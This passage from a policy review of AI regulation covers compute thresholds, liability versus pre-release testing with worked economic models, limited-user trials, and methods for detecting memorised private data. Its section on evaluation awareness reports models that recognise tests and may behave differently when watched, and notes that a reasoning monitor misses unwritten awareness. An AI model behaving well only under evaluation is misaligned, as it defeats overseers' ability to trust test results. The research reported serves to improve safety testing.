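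Tools also add to what a model can do. A language model by itself only produces text, but a developer can surround it with software, known as scaffolding, that treats some of that text as commands. The software might run a search or a piece of code, add the result to the prompt and let the model continue. Over many rounds, the system may repair a program or break into a network, which the model could not do with a single answer. A commentary in Fortune (2026) asks how anyone could predict what a system might do with a tool that didn't exist when a regulator certified the system.

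The same kind of software can search a collection of documents and paste relevant passages into the prompt, which can expose personal data. Even if a developer keeps every medical record out of training, a model connected to a hospital's files can still print a patient's diagnosis. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this risk. The remedy is to control which files the system can open and for whom.

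Finally, other people can fine-tune a model after release, which does change the weights. They may teach it a hospital's terminology or cheaply strip out its safety training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that developers can compress capable models to run on consumer hardware, where no cloud company sees what the models do.

Some of these additions are harder to cover with early rules than others. OpenAI trained o1 to reason before it released the model, so an inspector could have measured the improvement by giving the finished model plenty of time to think. An inspector who looked only at pretraining would have missed it. Tools, retrieved documents and other people's fine-tuning are harder to cover because they may not exist until after release.

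### What this does to thresholds based on training compute

Several governments have used the amount of computing used in training (training compute) to decide which models to regulate. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, used the same figure. Engineers often estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights by the number of training tokens and then by six. For the larger Olmo 3 model, with 32 billion weights and about 6 trillion tokens, this gives roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, a little over a tenth of the EU threshold.

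Lawmakers had good reasons for this approach. More compute reliably produced better models, and Caputo (2025) explains in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that regulators could track chips and energy to monitor the few companies able to afford that compute. The rules would apply to those companies and spare small developers and users.

Longer reasoning weakens the link between training compute and capability. If an operator lets a model write 100,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 1,000, each answer takes at least a hundred times as much computing, none of which counts toward a training threshold. Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10²⁶ training operations in a model that answers at once may need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or makes repeated attempts. The second model would fall below even the EU threshold. Those figures are illustrative rather than measured,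 but o1-mini, a small version of o1, is a real example. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047.

A fixed compute threshold also covers too many models as time passes. As computing gets cheaper, models that are no longer at the frontier exceed it, and the regulator spends its time on them. Raising the threshold fixes this but leaves out more small, capable models.

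Even counting the operations used to train a model is hard. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computing used to generate artificial training data, or the work lost when a training run fails and restarts from a checkpoint. If a model keeps learning during deployment, its training never ends. Each question has several reasonable answers, and a company near the threshold would prefer the answer that keeps its total below it.

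Training compute still matters. Caputo wrote in early 2025, amid reports that pretraining was reaching its limits, a prediction that has held up poorly. In November 2026, Anthropic was preparing another pretraining run, and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki still attributed new capabilities mainly to better text prediction. Ansari would keep compute thresholds as a first screen to identify models that deserve a closer look, which seems the right use for them.

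Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the large companies that build frontier systems instead of using model properties as the trigger. A law might cover any company that spends above a set amount each year on AI research or computing. It would then apply to both o1 and o1-mini, and to risks unrelated to a finished model, such as an employee sabotaging internal safety systems. But a small company could add tools to a powerful open model, fine-tune it, and still stay below the spending limit.

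### Open models and resilience

Rules on use are harder to enforce for open models. When a company hosts a model, a regulator can require it to keep records, watch for misuse and close accounts. When someone runs a downloaded copy at home, no company can do this. Using the copy to commit fraud is still a crime, but the police have to find the person, and the company that published the weights can't help them.

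Ansari's survey shows that overseeing models in use depends heavily on the provider's cooperation. It rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models in use, and finds that major providers already run the basic technology for 15 of them. None is adequate against a capable state that deploys a model itself, and fine-tuning can remove the controls built into the weights. Ansari also warns that monitoring queries intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not.

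Kapoor and Narayanan accept that open models will spread, and treat this as a reason to prepare for misuse. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier, so restrictions on the best ones gain little time. They say that voluntary testing before deployment could give defenders a useful head start, but they want most of the effort to go into resilience, which they define as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm.

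Much of this work has little to do with models. Hospitals, schools and power grids could use AI to find security flaws in their own software, and governments could pay security experts who report them. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders more thoroughly, which would hinder bioterrorists whether or not they had used a chatbot. Kapoor and Narayanan point to fuzzers, programs that feed software large numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found far more flaws than people could by hand, and defenders adopted them as standard tools because they were freely available.

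Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), while announcing a new research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their case for resilience no longer appears to depend on slow progress. They think the speed of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects on society more than the technology will, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. Alignment is only one of the defences they want, and they say resilience, which they call the most neglected, "must become central".

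This plan's weakness is that it depends on someone carrying it out. Slow organisations may delay AI's economic benefits, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to wait for such organisations. They also concede that the US government has underinvested in resilience, because resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, while the executive branch can issue an order to a single AI company on its own. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warned in *Load-Bearing* (December 2026) that the operators of US critical infrastructure were adopting AI faster than anyone could safeguard against the risks.

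## The case for testing the finished model before release

Testing a finished model before release lets regulators observe how it behaves before the public uses it. They can rely less on forecasts than if they acted before training, and they can prevent some of the harm that would occur if they waited for complaints. The most developed arguments for intervening at this stage come from economists, who ask which rule gets a company to take sensible precautions at the lowest total cost.

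### Lawsuits or safety rules

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that decide whether society should control a risk through lawsuits after the harm or through rules before it. Lawsuits work better when companies understand the risk better than the regulator does, because they leave the choice of precautions to the company. Rules work better when a company couldn't pay for the harm it might cause, or when it might never be sued. The fourth consideration is the cost of running each system.

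AI developers usually know more about their models than any agency does, which is a reason to rely on lawsuits rather than regulation. But lawsuits work poorly when a catastrophe causes more damage than any company could pay for, or when victims may never learn of the harm, as when a chatbot discloses someone's phone number.

In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell models how a company can take too little care when it faces only lawsuits. The company spends *x* on care, which lowers the probability *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. A company that faces only lawsuits replaces *h* with *q* × min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance that a victim sues and *y* is the value of everything the company owns. If the harm would be $100 million, the company owns $60 million, and victims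 sue half the time, the company takes only as much care as if the harm were $30 million.

A safety standard doesn't have this weakness, but the authority in Shavell's model can't tell dangerous companies from safe ones, so it sets one standard to suit the average. That standard is too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Shavell concludes that society should usually use both safety standards and liability. The authority can then set a lower standard than it would without liability, because the fear of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to exceed it.

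Testing each finished model would weaken Shavell's assumption that the regulator can't tell companies apart. The regulator could then set conditions for each model based on how it behaves.

### The lender example

Gillis and colleagues argue that algorithms make this kind of test possible where it wasn't before. A bank can't fully describe in advance how a human loan officer will decide, so a regulator has to restrict the officer's methods or wait for the results. A trained model is a mathematical function, so a tester can run it on thousands of invented applicants before the bank uses it on real ones. Testing also lets the regulator judge a lender on something the lender controls, whereas a regulator that looks only at defaults may punish a lender for a recession.

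In the worked example, a lender chooses among three policies. The risky policy lends to many people, and the conservative one lends only to very safe borrowers. The imprecise policy adds random errors, and nobody wants it. The economy then turns out good or bad. The regulator wants people to have access to credit but worries about borrowers who can't repay, and "utility" in the table measures how much it values the result.

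| Policy | Lender's profit (good / bad economy) | Regulator's utility (good / bad economy) | Visible outcome (good / bad economy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 6 / 2 | 5 / −1 | great / bad |
| Conservative | 4 / 1 | 2 / 2 | good / good |
| Imprecise | 2 / 0 | 1 / 0 | bad / bad |

Before choosing, the lender gets a hint about the economy from its training data. The hint is favourable three times in four, and the economy then turns out good with probability 2/3. If the hint is unfavourable, the economy is certain to be bad. Overall, the economy is good half the time.

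After a favourable hint, the lender and the regulator both prefer the risky policy. The lender expects (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 2), or about 4.67, from it, against 3 from the conservative policy. The regulator expects (2/3 × 5) − (1/3 × 1) = 3, against 2. After an unfavourable hint, the lender still prefers the risky policy (2 against 1), but the regulator prefers the conservative one (2 against −1). So they disagree only when the hint is unfavourable, which happens in a quarter of cases.

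With no rule, the lender always chooses the risky policy, and the regulator's expected utility is (1/2 × 5) − (1/2 × 1) = 2. If the regulator bans the risky policy, the lender chooses the conservative one, which also gives the regulator a utility of 2. The ban prevents the bad loans but gives up the good ones, and it cuts the lender's expected profit from 4 to 2.5.

Alternatively, the regulator could punish every bad outcome by reducing the lender's profit to −6. After a favourable hint, the lender would then expect (2/3 × 6) − (1/3 × 6) = 2 from the risky policy, less than the 3 it expects from the conservative policy. It would therefore choose the conservative policy even when the regulator would prefer the risky one, and the regulator would get 2 again.

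Now suppose the regulator audits the lender before release, at a cost of *c*. The regulator examines both the training data and the policy, and allows the risky policy only after a favourable hint. Its expected utility is (3/4 × 3) + (1/4 × 2) = 2.75, minus *c*. The audit is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.75. The lender also does better than under the ban, with an expected profit of 3.75.

Finally, the regulator could keep the same rule but check it only when the risky policy has led to a bad outcome. If the audit shows that the lender ignored an unfavourable hint, the regulator reduces the lender's profit to −6. The lender prefers the profit of 1 from the conservative policy, so it obeys. A lender that obeys still has a 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4 chance of getting a favourable hint and then a bad economy, and the regulator audits only in those cases. The regulator's utility is therefore 2.75 −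 *c*/4, and audits are worthwhile up to a cost of 3.

The example makes penalties look less effective than they can be. Gillis and colleagues point out that a milder penalty, which reduces profit to 0 instead of −6, would deter the lender only after an unfavourable hint. After a favourable hint, the risky policy would still be worth 2/3 × 6 = 4. The regulator would then get the full 2.75 without paying for any audit. By the same arithmetic, any penalty that leaves the lender with a profit between −3 and 1 would work.

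But a regulator has to know the lender's profits quite well to pick a number in that range. Gillis and colleagues add that penalties might fail if an unfavourable hint left some chance of a good economy, because a lender with little to lose might gamble on that chance.

### Why late audits are cheaper

The saving from *c* to *c*/4 follows a more general argument by Shavell. *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* (2012) gives the example of restaurants that need sprinklers. A sprinkler system costs $2,000 and lowers the chance of a $100,000 fire from 4% to 1%. A regulator that inspects every restaurant spends $500 on each check. If a court checks only after a fire, the expected cost per restaurant with sprinklers is 1% of $500, or $5. Restaurants still install the sprinklers, because going without would mean a 4% chance of paying $100,000.

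Random inspections reduce the difference but don't remove it. An inspector who can fine a restaurant $100,000 has to visit at least 2% of restaurants to make a $2,000 sprinkler system worth buying. Those visits cost an average of $10 across all restaurants. Checks after a fire are cheaper because restaurants without sprinklers have more fires and so are checked more often, while restaurants that comply are rarely checked.

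For AI, this supports having the regulator enforce a rule about the finished model only after something goes wrong, provided the company can pay and has kept the released version and its test records.

The threat of a late audit also has to be believable. In the lender example everyone obeys, so late audits never find a violation. A regulator with a tight budget will be tempted to skip them, and once lenders notice, they have no reason to obey. Gillis and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the regulator sticks to its announced policy.

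### When the harm is severe

In the example, the regulator loses only 1 when the risky policy coincides with a bad economy. Gillis and colleagues don't vary that figure, so the calculations below are not from their paper.

Let *L* be the loss. After a favourable hint, the regulator expects (2/3 × 5) − (1/3 × *L*) from the risky policy and 2 from the conservative one. The two are equal when *L* is 4. If *L* is higher, the regulator would refuse the risky policy whatever the audit found, so a flat ban gives it the same utility of 2 without an audit. If *L* is lower, a free audit beats the ban by 1 − *L*/4, which is 0.75 when *L* is 1 and 0.5 when *L* is 2. With no rule, the regulator's expected utility falls steadily as *L* rises, and is only 0.5 when *L* is 4.

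This result supports people who want outright bans on the most dangerous kinds of AI, but it depends on the quality of the test as well as the size of the harm. A favourable hint still leaves a one-in-three chance of a bad economy, which is a lot of doubt to accept when the harm could be catastrophic. If the remaining chance is *q*, a ban does as well as an audit when *L* reaches 3/*q* − 5. That threshold is 25 when *q* is one in ten and 295 when *q* is one in a hundred. Better tests would therefore let a regulator approve models that it would otherwise have to ban.

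A regulator can rely on a fairly crude test of whether a model leaks phone numbers, because an occasional miss does limited damage. But a test that crude would be nearly useless as a basis for approving a model that might help someone make a biological weapon.

Gillis and colleagues reach a compatible view in a different way. They think early restrictions make sense when later checks are expensive, when the company's interests differ sharply from the public's, or when the regulator mainly cares about which data the company uses. They also mention privacy as a reason, though their model leaves it out.

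### From loan policies to language models

A lender with three policies is much easier to audit than a language model because the regulator in the example knows every policy, every payoff and the probability of each hint. Nobody has comparable information about a chatbot, which can receive an almost unlimited variety of prompts. Gillis and colleagues accept that a regulator may have to work with a simplified description of a complex model, and that the choice of description matters. If the description separates only the imprecise policy from the other two, the regulator can't tell risky lending from conservative lending, and the audit is worthless. Likewise, a chatbot that recites patients' files could have the same overall accuracy score as one that doesn't.

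Testers can simplify the evaluation of a finished model in two ways. An "explainer" summarises how the model's decisions depend on a few chosen features, such as a borrower's income. A stress test runs the model on chosen cases, much as bank regulators ask how a bank would cope with a hypothetical recession. Stress tests suit language models better, since a tester can prompt the model for private data or dangerous instructions. But they only cover the cases that someone thought to include, and users may later connect the model to tools that the tester never tried.

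The example also has a clear point at which testing ends and use begins, but that point is less clear when a developer uses a new model internally. A law could require the audit before internal use, but the regulator would then have to decide when an experiment counts as use. A later section covers which governments test models before release and what powers they have.

### Models that notice the test

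A language model may behave differently in a test than in real use, because the prompt can reveal that the situation is artificial. A loan formula, by contrast, gives the same answer whether a tester or a bank enters the applicant's details. Researchers call a model's ability to recognize a test "evaluation awareness". According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model that detects a test may behave well because of it, or may behave badly because it treats actions in a simulation as having no real consequences. The test could therefore make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

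*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a case, reported by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

A model can register a test without mentioning it. The same study trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the classifier for each model's best layer could tell which was the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This shows that the models contain information about the test, but not that they act on it.

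*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) separates three questions in experiments on 37 open models: whether a model detects the test, whether detecting it changes the model's safety behaviour, and whether the apparent detection is only a reaction to the format of the prompt. A regulator would need answers to all three before deciding how far to discount a test result.

Models show fewer signs of recognising a test when it resembles ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compared traditional alignment tests with simulations of ordinary use. Signs of test awareness were roughly 100 to 1,000 times as common in the traditional tests as in real traffic, but in the simulations they were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rate. One of the measures relied on a monitor that read the model's written reasoning, so it would miss any awareness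 the model didn't write down. Simulations of ordinary use will also contain few attempts to build a weapon, so regulators probably still need purpose-built tests for rare dangers, even though models recognise those tests more easily.

The same researchers found no written signs of this awareness in tests of capability, such as mathematics problems. Tests for memorised text are probably less affected too, at least when a pretrained model is only continuing a passage. But for severe harms, a model that behaves well only during tests raises *q*, the chance in the calculation above that a dangerous model passes, so an audit that seemed good enough to replace a ban may no longer be.

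### Trials with a limited number of users

Regulators can also learn about a model by letting some people use it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analyse a two-stage policy in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator first decides whether the developer may release the model to everyone or must try it on a limited group. After a trial, the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the model.

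Liability can fail to prevent a harmful release even when the developer can pay for all the damage and victims are sure to sue, because the developer and the regulator may honestly disagree about the risk. Suppose a developer expects to earn $50 million from a release that could cause $1 billion in damage. The regulator puts the chance of damage at 10%, so it expects $100 million in harm. The developer puts the chance at 1%, so it expects to pay only $10 million in damages and goes ahead with the release.

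Charging the developer in advance could work if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was. But more optimistic developers would have to pay more, which would give them a reason to pretend to be worried. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it applies whatever the developer believes.

The trial should be just large enough that what it teaches justifies the harm it may cause. In the model, the chance of learning something useful from *m* users is (*m*/*κ*)^*α*, where *κ* is the number of users needed to be certain and *α* is less than 1. If *κ* is 10,000 and *α* is 1/2, a trial with 100 users has a 10% chance of teaching something useful and one with 2,500 users has a 50% chance, so the first users add the most. The developer would choose a larger trial than the regulator would, because it ignores most of the harm to other people and expects less harm than the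 regulator does.

Trials serve no purpose if the developer can't undo them. Guerreiro and colleagues would then have the regulator allow or forbid the release based on what it already knows. This reasoning, like Collingridge's, favours hosting a model before publishing its weights.

Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos as a real case of the behaviour they describe. It shows that a company may limit a release voluntarily, but cybersecurity partners may use Claude Mythos very differently from the public. The paper's model assumes that all users are alike, so it can't be used to estimate how much a trial with selected partners reveals about other users.

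The larger assumption is that the regulator's view of the risk is the right one to use. Guerreiro and colleagues measure society's welfare by the regulator's beliefs and assume that developers are at least as optimistic. If the regulator is too pessimistic, the same policy keeps useful models off the market. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2025), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, relax a different assumption, that the regulator knows how the developer learns about risk. They still recommend a quantity limit that changes as evidence comes in, with no extra tax on use below it.

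Financial regulators have run supervised trials called sandboxes since Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the idea. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. In May 2026 the European Commission was still working out the details, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

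Evidence on regulatory sandboxes is limited so far. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds evidence that financial sandboxes benefit participating companies, but none on whether the resulting products benefit anyone else. Those sandboxes usually loosen the rules for participants, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues propose a trial that restricts the developer. Allen's findings are therefore more a reason to be wary of the name "sandbox" than a test of their proposal.

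### Who has to pass the test

A bank or hospital often adapts a model that another company built, so a regulator also has to decide which of them must meet the standard. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak rule for the business that adapts the model can make the final product less safe.

In the simplest version, the developer first brings the model to a certain level of safety, and the adapting business then raises it further. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company pays the square of the amount it adds. Suppose they split the revenue equally. With no rule, each adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue. The final safety level is 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875, which is its 0.25 share of revenue minus 0.0625 in costs.

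Now the regulator requires the adapting business to reach at least 0.49. The developer can stop investing in safety, because the adapting business has to meet the standard anyway. The adapting business does all the safety work at a cost of 0.2401 and keeps a profit of 0.0049, barely enough to stop it from giving up. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the final product is slightly less safe than it would have been without the rule.

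The rule reduces safety only slightly here, but it moves all the work to one company. That shift would matter more in practice than in the model if a hospital had to repair a fault that only the developer could have fixed cheaply. Laufer and colleagues prove that, however the two companies share the revenue, some weak standard will backfire in this way. A standard above 0.5 can't have this effect.

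Rules for both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the adapting business must reach 1, each adds 0.5 and earns 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Safety doubles, and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They couldn't achieve this with an informal promise, because once the developer had done its part, the adapting business would save money by adding only 0.25.

This result depends on customers paying more for a safer product. Where buyers can't see the difference in safety, as with a model that has memorised strangers' phone numbers, the companies gain less from a shared standard and have more reason to resist it. Laufer and colleagues also simulate games in which the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and both effects still appear in many of them.

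## Can memorised data be detected early in training?

A developer who finds out halfway through training that the model can recite patients' phone numbers can still retrain from an earlier checkpoint or abandon the run before paying for the rest. The developer only needs the test's positive results to be correct. A regulator who wants to clear a model also needs the test to miss very little memorised data. Early tests are much better at detecting memorised data than at ruling it out, and they work better in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

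### What a pretraining checkpoint gives away

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked whether a developer could forecast which sequences a large model would memorise. They used Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. Every model trained on the same data in the same published order, so the researchers knew which data each checkpoint had been trained on. Their memorisation test used 32 tokens of prompt and 32 of continuation instead of 50 and 50.

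They then compared the finished 12-billion-weight model with stand-ins that took less compute to train, namely smaller finished models and its own earlier checkpoints. In the table, precision is the share of the stand-in's memorised sequences that the finished model also memorised. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised sequences that the stand-in also memorised. The compute column gives a rough estimate, calculated by multiplying the number of weights by the amount of training data.

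| Stand-in | Share of full training compute | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished model, 70 million weights | under 1% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| Finished model, 1.4 billion weights | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| Finished model, 6.9 billion weights | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12-billion checkpoint, 16% trained | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 12-billion checkpoint, 58% trained | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12-billion checkpoint, 86% trained | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

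If the finished model will memorise 1,000 of the sequences it has read by the first of these checkpoints, the checkpoint already reproduces 500 of them, plus about 45 others that the model later forgets. Reproducing a sequence is therefore a reliable sign that the finished model will memorise it, but failing to reproduce one is little evidence that it won't. The researchers cared most about recall, the share of eventually memorised sequences that the checkpoint already reproduces, because a false alarm wastes only a cheap partial run, while a miss means paying for a full model that leaks memorised data. An early draft of the paper reported much higher recall for checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code. The corrected version concludes that neither method is reliable unless the developer first spends a sizeable part of the full budget.

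In *Position*, Biderman and colleagues later described checkpoints as better predictors than smaller finished models, but the corrected figures don't support this when both use the same amount of computing. The 6.9-billion-parameter model predicted 80% of the memorised sequences, while the checkpoint that took about as much computing predicted 71%. Checkpoints may well be the more practical warning, though, because a developer training the large model produces them anyway, whereas a smaller model has to be trained separately.

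A checkpoint also can't have memorised data it hasn't been trained on. The recall figures for checkpoints cover only the first 23 million sequences, about a sixth of the dataset, because the earliest checkpoint had been trained on no more than that. A model that passes a check at that point could still memorise data from the other five-sixths. The researchers hoped that developers could put sensitive data first so that an early check would cover it, but they relied on the finding, since overturned, that the order of training data doesn't affect memorisation.

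Testing the whole dataset is also impractical. Running it through a model once takes about a third of the computing needed to train the model. For the larger Olmo 3 model, that would be roughly $770,000 per checkpoint at the prices used earlier. Someone therefore has to decide which records are sensitive enough to test.

### Half-learned passages

A test that counts only perfect recitations misses text the model has mostly learned. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) re-examined the Pythia models to see when memorisation forms. They chose 128 sequences for each model, half of which the finished model could recite. Within each half, some sequences appeared more than five times in the training data and others five times or fewer.

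The one-billion-weight model began predicting the memorised sequences better than the rest within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, about 7% of the way through, its top choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences, almost double the rate for the others. Halfway through training, it could still recite only about half of the memorised sequences in full, a test it fails if it gets a single token wrong.

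Eichin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart at each checkpoint. It used the model's loss on a passage and five measurements of how training affects that passage, such as whether an update from the passage itself moves the weights in a direction that helps the model predict it. The classifier was right 90.6% of the time at step 10,000 and 96.1% at step 40,000, compared with 50% for guessing. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, accuracy at step 10,000 was 88.3% using all six inputs but 77.3% using the loss alone. Larger models also predict ordinary text well, so a low loss is weaker evidence of memorisation.

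The measurements also suggest why the model memorises some passages only after many copies and others after few. Updates from the rest of the data kept weakening its memorisation of the heavily repeated passages, so it had to be trained on them again. This interference affected the rarer memorised passages much less. Deduplication, which the next section covers, would probably do less to prevent memorisation of these rarer passages.

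These accuracy figures overstate how well the method would work in practice, because half of the test passages were memorised. Suppose a model will memorise 1,000 of a million sequences, and a classifier misjudges 10% of those and 10% of the rest. It would flag 900 sequences that will be memorised and 99,900 that won't be. Eichin and colleagues also say that computing their measurements over a whole training set is infeasible. The method could suit a short list of sensitive records, such as a file of patients' phone numbers, but it can't search the dataset for problems nobody has thought of.

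Between 10% and 20% of the sequences that the 2023 study had listed as memorised failed the same test when researchers repeated it on their own machines, probably because of small numerical differences in hardware and software. If a legal limit were based on exact matches, the same model could pass on one computer and fail on another. Counting near-matches as well would make the result less sensitive to these differences.

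The timing of a check also matters. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that models absorb text most readily 10% to 20% of the way through training, and other evidence that memorisation jumps at the end. A check at 25% would probably catch more than one at 5%, but neither could replace a check of the finished weights. Biderman and colleagues list predicting which specific sequences a large model will memorise as an open problem.

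### Watching a fine-tuning run

Memorised data is easier to detect during fine-tuning. The dataset is often small enough to test every record, and the company that assembled it can usually remove records. Fine-tuning is also when a hospital or bank is most likely to add its own private data.

Slack and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning*, fine-tuned models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion weights on up to 5,000 examples at a time, for up to eight passes. After each pass, they gave the model 12 to 20 tokens of an example and checked whether it produced the next 20. Memorisation rose steeply in the first few passes, often before the model reached its best results on new text or on its task. Developers commonly stop training when performance peaks, which may therefore be too late to prevent memorisation.

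They found that partial copying is an earlier sign of memorisation. Their score measures how many runs of four, five or six consecutive tokens from the true continuation appear in the model's output, in any order. If a record continues "was admitted on Tuesday with chest pain and a mild fever", a model that writes "on Tuesday with chest pain" in the middle of an otherwise different sentence fails the exact test but gets a positive score. Examples usually scored well above the rest one pass before the model memorised them.

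The researchers used the score as a stopping rule, ending fine-tuning once the average score across the training examples passed 20 out of 100. In a Pythia model with 12 billion weights, this cut the memorised share from 21.8% to 9.8%. They also tried penalising the model during training for becoming much more confident about a run of tokens than the original model was. This cut the share to 6.5% and hurt performance less than the stopping rule did. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the stopping rule cut the share from 25.7% to 11.6%, and the penalty cut it to 7.4%.

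The paper's headline reduction of "up to 40%" compares the penalty with the stopping rule, and the average across the models was about a third. Compared with fine-tuning without protection, the penalty achieved a 70% reduction in the 12-billion-parameter model. The penalty requires more computation, because the developer has to run the original model alongside the new one throughout.

Even with the better result, the model can still recite 6.5% of the passages, or about 325 in a dataset of 5,000 examples. The stopping rule also depends on an average, which can stay low while the model learns a few records perfectly. Medical phrases were among the most easily memorised kinds of text in the study, many of them within the first two passes through the data. A hospital would do better to check each record's score than to rely on the average.

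### Predicting memorisation before fine-tuning starts

In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (November 2026), Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith take measurements on a pretrained model before fine-tuning and use them to predict which of the fine-tuning records it will memorise.

The method needs one ordinary fine-tuning run to train its classifier. The researchers fine-tuned a model on a million sequences of 128 tokens, used the 50-token test to see which ones it had memorised, and excluded any that the pretrained model could already reproduce. They then used the pretrained model to take six measurements of each remaining sequence, and trained the classifier to predict from these whether fine-tuning would lead to memorisation. The classifier can score new data without another fine-tuning run.

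One measurement is how far a standard compression program can shrink the text, since repetitive text shrinks more. Two others are how poorly the model predicts the sequence's tokens on average and how much this varies between tokens. The remaining three come from a trial training step on that sequence alone: how strongly the sequence affects the weights, and how much the loss falls, both in absolute terms and as a share of the starting loss. The researchers undid each trial step before moving to the next sequence. On average, the sequences that models later memorised were more compressible and easier to predict, and a single step reduced their loss by a larger share.

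The table gives the classifier's accuracy as an AUC. An AUC of 0.9 means that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen memorised sequence as riskier than a randomly chosen non-memorised one 90% of the time. Guessing gives 0.5. The three AUCs are for Pythia, Qwen and Llama models with between 1 and 1.5 billion weights. The last three columns give the share of sequences that the Qwen model memorised after fine-tuning on all the data, on the data minus a random 10%, and on the data minus the 10% that the classifier ranked as riskiest.

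| Data | AUC (Pythia / Qwen / Llama) | All data | Minus random 10% | Minus riskiest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.997 / 0.991 / 0.994 | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% |
| Books | 0.999 / 0.994 / 0.996 | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0% |
| Mathematics | 0.983 / 0.991 / 0.986 | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Code | 0.944 / 0.972 / 0.938 | 3.72% | 3.65% | 1.87% |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.900 / 0.899 / 0.875 | 4.87% | 4.54% | 2.90% |
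| Emails | 0.985 / 0.892 / 0.850 | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Removing a random 10% made little difference, so the improvement comes from choosing the right sequences to remove. The model lost almost no quality. Its perplexity on new text of the same kind rose by at most 1.6%, and its scores on five standard benchmarks changed by no more than 1.7 points. Most of these results come from a single run, though the code experiment gave nearly the same figures when repeated three times.

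The method looks close to a solution for web text, where the problem was small to begin with. A rate of 0.039% is about 390 sequences in a million, and the samples in the paper include text that isn't private, such as cookie notices, property-listing disclaimers and Bible verses. The removal experiment left out the emails, the dataset with the most obvious personal content.

### Why chat data is hardest, and what happens as models grow

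Chatbot conversations gave the poorest results in the removal test. A developer who inspected the 1% of web sequences that the classifier ranked riskiest would find 92% to 99% of those the model was going to memorise. For conversations, the same effort would find only 6% to 9%. Even a perfect ranking could not close the whole gap, because if a model memorises 4.6% of the data, only about a fifth of those sequences can fit into the top 1%. The classifier still finds far fewer conversations than a perfect ranking would.

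The trial step helps explain why. In the conversations, between 21% and 26% of the memorised sequences responded to it unusually slowly compared with others that started from a similar loss. These slow sequences look to the classifier like text the model will not memorise. In the code, mathematics, web and book data, at most 10% of the memorised sequences responded this slowly.

The slow-responding conversations that were memorised tend to contain text that is repeated elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. The researchers paired memorised sequences with non-memorised ones that had nearly the same starting loss and the same response to the trial step. They then counted how often eight-token pieces of each continuation occurred elsewhere in the dataset. In the Pythia experiment, the median count among slow-responding conversations was about 5,600 for memorised sequences and 84 for the others.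 Measurements on one sequence at a time can't detect this repetition, because it is in the rest of the dataset.

In the main experiments, the researchers removed duplicate sequences from the classifier's training data to see whether it could predict memorisation that duplication doesn't explain. When they kept the duplicates and gave the classifier a count of them, its AUC for conversations rose to about 0.97 for all three model families. So a company with chat logs should count repeats as well as measure each message.

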